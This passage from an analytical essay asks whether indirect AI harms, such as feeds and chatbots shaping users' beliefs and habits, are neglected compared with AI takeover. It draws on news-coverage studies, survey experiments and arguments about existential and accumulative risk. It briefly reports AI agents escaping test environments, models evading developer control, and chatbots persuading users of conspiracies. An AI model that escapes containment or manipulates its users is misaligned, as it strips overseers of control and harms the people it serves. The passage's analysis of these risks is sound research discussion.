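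Companies could also change when they ask for ratings. A thumbs-up given seconds after a reply measures how it felt to read. If the company asked the woman a month later whether she was glad she had followed the advice, she might answer differently, particularly if her sister had stopped speaking to her. Training on delayed answers would probably discourage the messages that users regret sending. It would do less for people an assistant has convinced of a conspiracy, because most such people in the Claude conversations still believed it and had no regrets to report.

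## Whether and why these harms get less attention than AI takeover

People who don't regret what a chatbot or a feed has done to them rarely complain, and harm that nobody complains about is easy to overlook. Some critics think indirect harms also lose attention to a more dramatic worry, that AI systems will seize control from humans. The takeover is usually imagined as fast and decisive, and many scenarios end in human extinction, so researchers class them as "existential" risks. Counting news articles, grants and laws is a rough way to test whether the critics are right.

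### What the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) drew on English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported risks or harms and to sort each into one or more categories.

| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
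| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, fake election news |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Hate speech, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Existential risks ranked fifth of six risk categories by coverage. Cognitive risks, the category closest to the harms of feeds and chatbots, got about twice as much. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), but these risks made up less than a tenth of articles in every region.

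The printed instructions for GPT-4o's sorting define existential threats with a sentence about fairness and unequal access, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o still found 95% of the existential risks in a sample that people had labelled, so it probably relied on the category's name. About a quarter of the risks it classified as existential were something else, which suggests that the 7.2% figure is a little high.

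The search terms are a bigger problem. Allaham and colleagues searched for articles containing any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", but none of them concerned feeds, recommendations or social media. Almost any article about machines wiping out humanity mentions AI, while an article about a boy who can't stop watching TikTok may not. The study therefore misses an unknown amount of coverage of indirect harm. Deception and manipulation appeared in 18.5% of the articles, but this mostly meant people using AI to fool others, not feeds changing their users.

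In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. "Human-computer interaction", which covers over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, got the least coverage in every country. The table compares it with "AI system safety", the domain that includes takeover.

| Country | Human-computer interaction | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
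|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| India | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 8.3% | 18.4% |

System safety seems to get about twice as much coverage, but the domain includes ordinary failures as well as takeover, so we can't tell from the table whether takeover gets more coverage than over-reliance. In America, left-leaning outlets tended to write about problems with unreliable products, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control.

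The two studies use similar search terms and cover the same period, so they aren't independent evidence. Both end before fears of takeover entered mainstream politics in 2025 and 2026, and the balance of coverage may have changed since. But neither supports the idea that newspapers were preoccupied with extinction during the period studied.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in America and Britain for three experiments in 2024. Some read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes on one or more of three measures: how capable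 AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how serious they would be.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating. In the third experiment, people in every group thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones.

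In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. They also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely, though that difference could easily be chance. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop in perceived impact had a *P* value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

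This borderline drop did not recur in the third experiment. A second drop would have been a reason to worry. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and each of them rated every outcome instead of one chosen at random. The effect on perceived impact was a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers dismiss other harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can worry about one harm without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on takeover can't spend the same morning on feeds.

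### Searches, grants and laws

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hundreds of researchers and executives then signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings drew attention away from present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen afterwards.

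*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from 2023 that warnings about existential risk did not draw attention away from other AI harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most other topics showed no clear link.

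Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The main exception was Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions about risks concerned existential dangers or closely related ones.

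This evidence is suggestive at best. Every kind of interest in AI was growing after ChatGPT's release, and present harms might have got even more attention without the warnings. The evidence is also dated, and President Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

More recent laws and grants give mixed evidence about which harms get more attention. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading their control. Two weeks later he signed another requiring companion chatbots to regularly remind children to take a break. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. Also in 2025, a group of American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on areas such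 as democracy and jobs, while Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on takeover, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. These are only two funding announcements, so they can't show which cause gets more money overall.

Feeds already get plenty of attention. Meta has reached a settlement with the American states, and the European Commission has made findings against Meta and TikTok. But lawyers and officials mostly treat the harms from feeds as problems of social media, consumer protection or child safety. People who compile lists of AI risks, count AI news or hold AI summits seldom include them.

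Most of the evidence about "present harms" therefore concerns harms other than behavioural shaping. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. The grants went mainly to groups that fight discrimination. Even if these causes get plenty of attention compared with extinction, a slow change in what people want or how they spend their evenings could be neglected compared with both. The complaint about neglect is weak for the harms of social media in general, but fairly strong for behavioural shaping as a subject within AI research and policy.

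### Why indirect harms might be overlooked

#### Dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people judge a hazard largely by how much dread it inspires. They dread things that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The members ranked X-rays 22nd, but the experts ranked them 7th.

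An AI takeover inspires dread, as nuclear power does. A feed is more like an X-ray, because it is familiar, people use it willingly and a single session isn't fatal. Dread probably helps to explain why takeover makes a gripping story, but not why newspapers gave existential risks so little space or why Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought them less likely. Dread can also draw attention to indirect harms, because unseen dangers to children especially frighten parents.

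#### No single event and no obvious victim

Journalists need an event to report, and a feed that deprives millions of people of a little sleep every night never provides one. Evidence is mixed on whether people also respond less to statistics than to a named victim. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named seven-year-old girl in Mali but only $1.14 when they read statistics about hunger. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no such difference.

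Even if the effect is real, it applies to only some indirect harms. The lawsuits against Meta and TikTok have named victims, and Nylah Anderson's death after a "blackout challenge" was a distinct event. Harms made up of many small losses are the ones that lack identifiable victims. AI takeover has had no victims so far, so a lack of victims can't explain why feeds would get less attention than takeover. People who warn about takeover have been better at creating events, such as open letters and resignations.

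#### Difficulty proving the cause

Researchers have run large experiments on feeds, and many found small effects or none. An official who reads that switching off Facebook's algorithm did not change users' politics has a reason to turn to other problems, even if the experiment could not have detected the effects of years of use. Researchers cannot run an experiment on an AI takeover, so no similar result can reduce concern about it.

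This gives takeover an advantage among people who already take it seriously, but a disadvantage among others, many of whom dismiss a danger that nobody has measured. The difficulty of proving that feeds cause harm better explains why their critics lose particular arguments than why they might lose attention to takeover.

#### Control of the data

Platforms decide who can study them. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation for their experiments. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed outsiders what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can test a chatbot by typing to it, but they can't rerun Instagram's feed with different ranking weights.

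The platforms' control of data is probably an important reason why the evidence on ranking is so thin, especially for teenagers and video apps, and thin evidence makes the subject easier to ignore. Some researchers have worked without the platforms' cooperation by using browser extensions, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. European rules that took effect in October 2025 also let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create.

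#### Company interests

A company that runs a feed may benefit if the public worries about something else, but this doesn't mean that such companies promote fears of takeover. The best-known counterexample is Nick Clegg, who said as Meta's president of global affairs that current problems with AI deserved full attention, and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction came mainly from companies that build advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of these three, only Google DeepMind had a parent company that also owned a major feed, on YouTube.

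#### Separate research communities

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives two possible reasons why researchers who study existential risks interact so little with those who study social risks. Work on takeover developed around reinforcement learning and hypothetical agents pursuing goals, while work on social risks covered many other kinds of software. Leading writers on takeover also often subscribe to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or to longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Some researchers on social risks find these views objectionable or irrelevant.

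A feed that slowly changes its users is too mundane for people who study powerful agents. People who study bias also miss it, because it can do this without treating anyone unfairly. The case of the girl whose app led her to starvation diaries, for example, didn't quite fit any category in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

The communities aren't completely separate. Krueger, Carroll and Russell, who are known for their work on AI safety, produced much of the theory of how systems can gain by changing people, and Kasirzadeh co-wrote the study of user tampering. Even so, the separation between communities seems the most convincing of these explanations, because it accounts for why these harms were neglected within AI research while courts and parliaments were paying attention to them.

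### The distraction argument

Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, lists wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography among the real dangers. Hanna and Bender think that AI companies use frightening but speculative research to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, and that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or industry-funded academics. Their description of language models as unable to reason now looks wrong, but their argument about attention doesn't depend on it.

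Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It argues that this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

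Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument so that each step is open to challenge:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, helps AI companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim laws at future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
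3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They aren't neutral, because one of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

They accept that investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fears. This is plausible for private investors, who could see that the product was popular. It is less convincing as a reply to *Nature*'s point about countries, because a government that hears a technology could make its owner all-powerful has an obvious reason to want it first.

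They respond to the point about executives by arguing that rich industries have long dominated policy without any talk of extinction. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. This shows that AI executives didn't need the warnings to be influential, though the warnings may still have helped them look responsible. Many academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement.

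The reply about how companies steer debate is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks. But an apology after a scandal is little evidence of what a company prefers to talk about at other times. Their better point is that the strategy would be risky, since frightening the public about AI could easily lead to stricter rules now.

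California offers good evidence that talk of extinction has not distracted politicians from other AI harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of extinction had distracted him, we would expect the reverse. In 2025 he signed both kinds of law, which also suggests that a legislature can deal with both.

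Premise 2 assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. That attention could instead come from subjects unrelated to AI, or fear of extinction might make people more interested in AI's other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudiced material from training data might reduce bias but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

The argument that concern about AI takeover distracts from these harms is unproven in the form its advocates gave it, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the version about public opinion. A narrower version, that funding for takeover research draws researchers away from these harms, deserves more research. If well-funded fellowships exist only for takeover, a talented young computer scientist might choose it over studying algorithmic feeds, and measures of public concern wouldn't detect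 that loss. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

### The case for paying more attention to takeover

Even if AI takeover does get more attention from AI researchers, it may deserve it. The philosopher Huw Price argues for a principle he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) compares this to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms because missing one heart attack could do so much harm.

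A rough calculation suggests that even a small chance of takeover can outweigh the harm from feeds. If feeds seriously harm 10 million people over the next ten years, and ten such harms are as bad as one death, the total is as bad as a million deaths. A takeover that killed all eight billion people would be 8,000 times worse, so its expected toll would be higher if its chance over the same decade were above 1 in 8,000. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. At 5%, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths, 400 times that of the feeds. Counting future generations would widen the gap.

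Price thinks a tolerable chance of extinction would be at most about 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. He also cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers' warnings about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. He concludes that dismissing experts is reckless when a mistake would do so much harm.

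The case for giving takeover more attention is stronger because nobody would be able to correct the mistake after a successful takeover. Feeds can be corrected quickly. X can change its ranking weights within a day if they prove harmful, and Facebook changed its feed within days around the 2020 election. Society can therefore learn from its mistakes with feeds, although that is no comfort to families whose children have died.

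The evidence has also changed since 2023, when the *Washington Post* called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". AI agents have since got out of test environments meant to contain them. These escapes show that developers can lose control of their systems, which is a necessary step in most takeover scenarios. They don't show that an agent wants power or could overpower humanity.

One objection is that large enough stakes could justify almost anything. If someone threatens to destroy a trillion worlds unless we hand over our wallets, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to favour paying him. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that it isn't relevant here, because experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer if you trust those estimates, but leading researchers disagree widely about them.

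Another objection is that the size of a harm alone doesn't tell us where effort would do most good. Suppose a million dollars would reduce the harm from feeds by 1%, which is as good as preventing 10,000 deaths. To do as much good against takeover, the money would have to remove one forty-thousandth of a 5% risk. It might remove far more than that, or nothing. Nobody can measure such a change, whereas an experiment can show within weeks whether moving hostile posts down a feed makes people less hostile.

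*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why industry leaders who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone didn't shut down their data centres. That was a fair challenge to the companies' sincerity, but a danger that is years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes longer.

The stakes therefore justify giving takeover more attention than feeds, perhaps much more, but they don't justify ignoring feeds. This reasoning also applies more to some institutions than to others. A consumer protection agency with no expertise in advanced AI would accomplish little by giving up its work on children's apps to study takeover. Price himself wants the same community to work on both short-term and long-term risks, and calls the quarrel between the two sides unnecessary.

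### Joining the two concerns

Some people on each side think work on one problem helps with the other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, Brauner and Chan warned of extinction but argued that dealing with AI's present problems could help prevent it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is sceptical about superintelligence but reaches a similar conclusion. It points out that a flawed and not very intelligent system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

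How much work on these harms overlaps with work on AI takeover depends on the policy. Rules that give outside researchers access to companies' systems would help both people who study feeds and people who study takeover, while a two-hour limit on Instagram would not help prevent a takeover.

#### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh argues that social harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, on which the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning against humanity. On her accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a fairly modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

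Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale. Each year, AI-driven disruptions reduce this capacity by 5 and repairs restore 3, so after 25 years it has fallen to 50. A financial crisis of size 60, which the society would once have survived, now destroys it. Investigators might blame the crisis, although the disruptions had been weakening the society for 25 years.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation, weakened security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Feeds could contribute to several of these. For example, people who distrust newspapers and despise their neighbours may respond badly to a pandemic, even if neither problem would be catastrophic alone.

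The hypothesis is coherent but hard to test. Kasirzadeh says that social harms become existentially dangerous when they cross critical thresholds, but leaves setting those thresholds to others. Without them, we can't tell whether a society is close to collapse or merely unhappy. The measured effects of ranking also give little support to the idea that feeds are gradually weakening society, because they are mostly small and nobody knows whether they accumulate or fade.

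People can also be tempted to use the hypothesis to make any harm sound existential. A campaigner against autoplay could say that lost sleep weakens resilience, which might contribute to a collapse. To make that case honestly, she would have to estimate how much autoplay contributes, which might be almost nothing.

#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does more of what people used to do, institutions have less reason to consider people's interests. The economy could keep growing and the state could become more efficient while people lost their influence over both.

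Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over culture too, as AI systems produce more of what they read and watch. They argue that a loss of influence in one area can spread to others. Citizens whose work nobody needs have less bargaining power with their government, and a government that relies on AI has less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any single breakthrough, because each company and country can have good reasons for each step it takes toward relying on AI.

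*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses this scenario to trace a path from capable AI to its widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who can't afford basic necessities. Many systems and organisations contribute, so switching off a single machine wouldn't prevent the harm. Much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's needs are met.

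Feeds offer a small present-day comparison. The Polish party that said it had posted more negative messages because of Facebook's formula was adapting to software instead of to what its voters wanted. This could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. But the party still needed those voters to win elections, so its incentives changed without the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

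Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for treating technology as the main force and people as spectators. Jedlička says that feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them and fight about it. How people interpret AI also matters, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the biggest disruptions may come from conflict over what people think AI is about to do, and calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

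The history of feeds supports part of this criticism. Parents sued, employees leaked documents, states forced Meta to accept limits, and European officials challenged the ranking itself. In the example of the society with a capacity of 100, such efforts would raise yearly repairs from 3 to 5, so no damage would accumulate.

Yet nearly twenty years passed between the launch of Facebook's News Feed and Meta's settlement with the states, which is a long time to wait for a correction if the technology is changing quickly. The criticism is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who clearly think people can respond, since they call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence.

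Their best reply is that disempowerment would weaken the people who resist it. The settlement with Meta depended on elected attorneys general, independent judges and a company that needed to keep its American users. If officials no longer depended on voters and companies no longer depended on human customers, the same lawsuit might never reach court. Conflict could still prevent that future, but only if it started while people had enough power to win.
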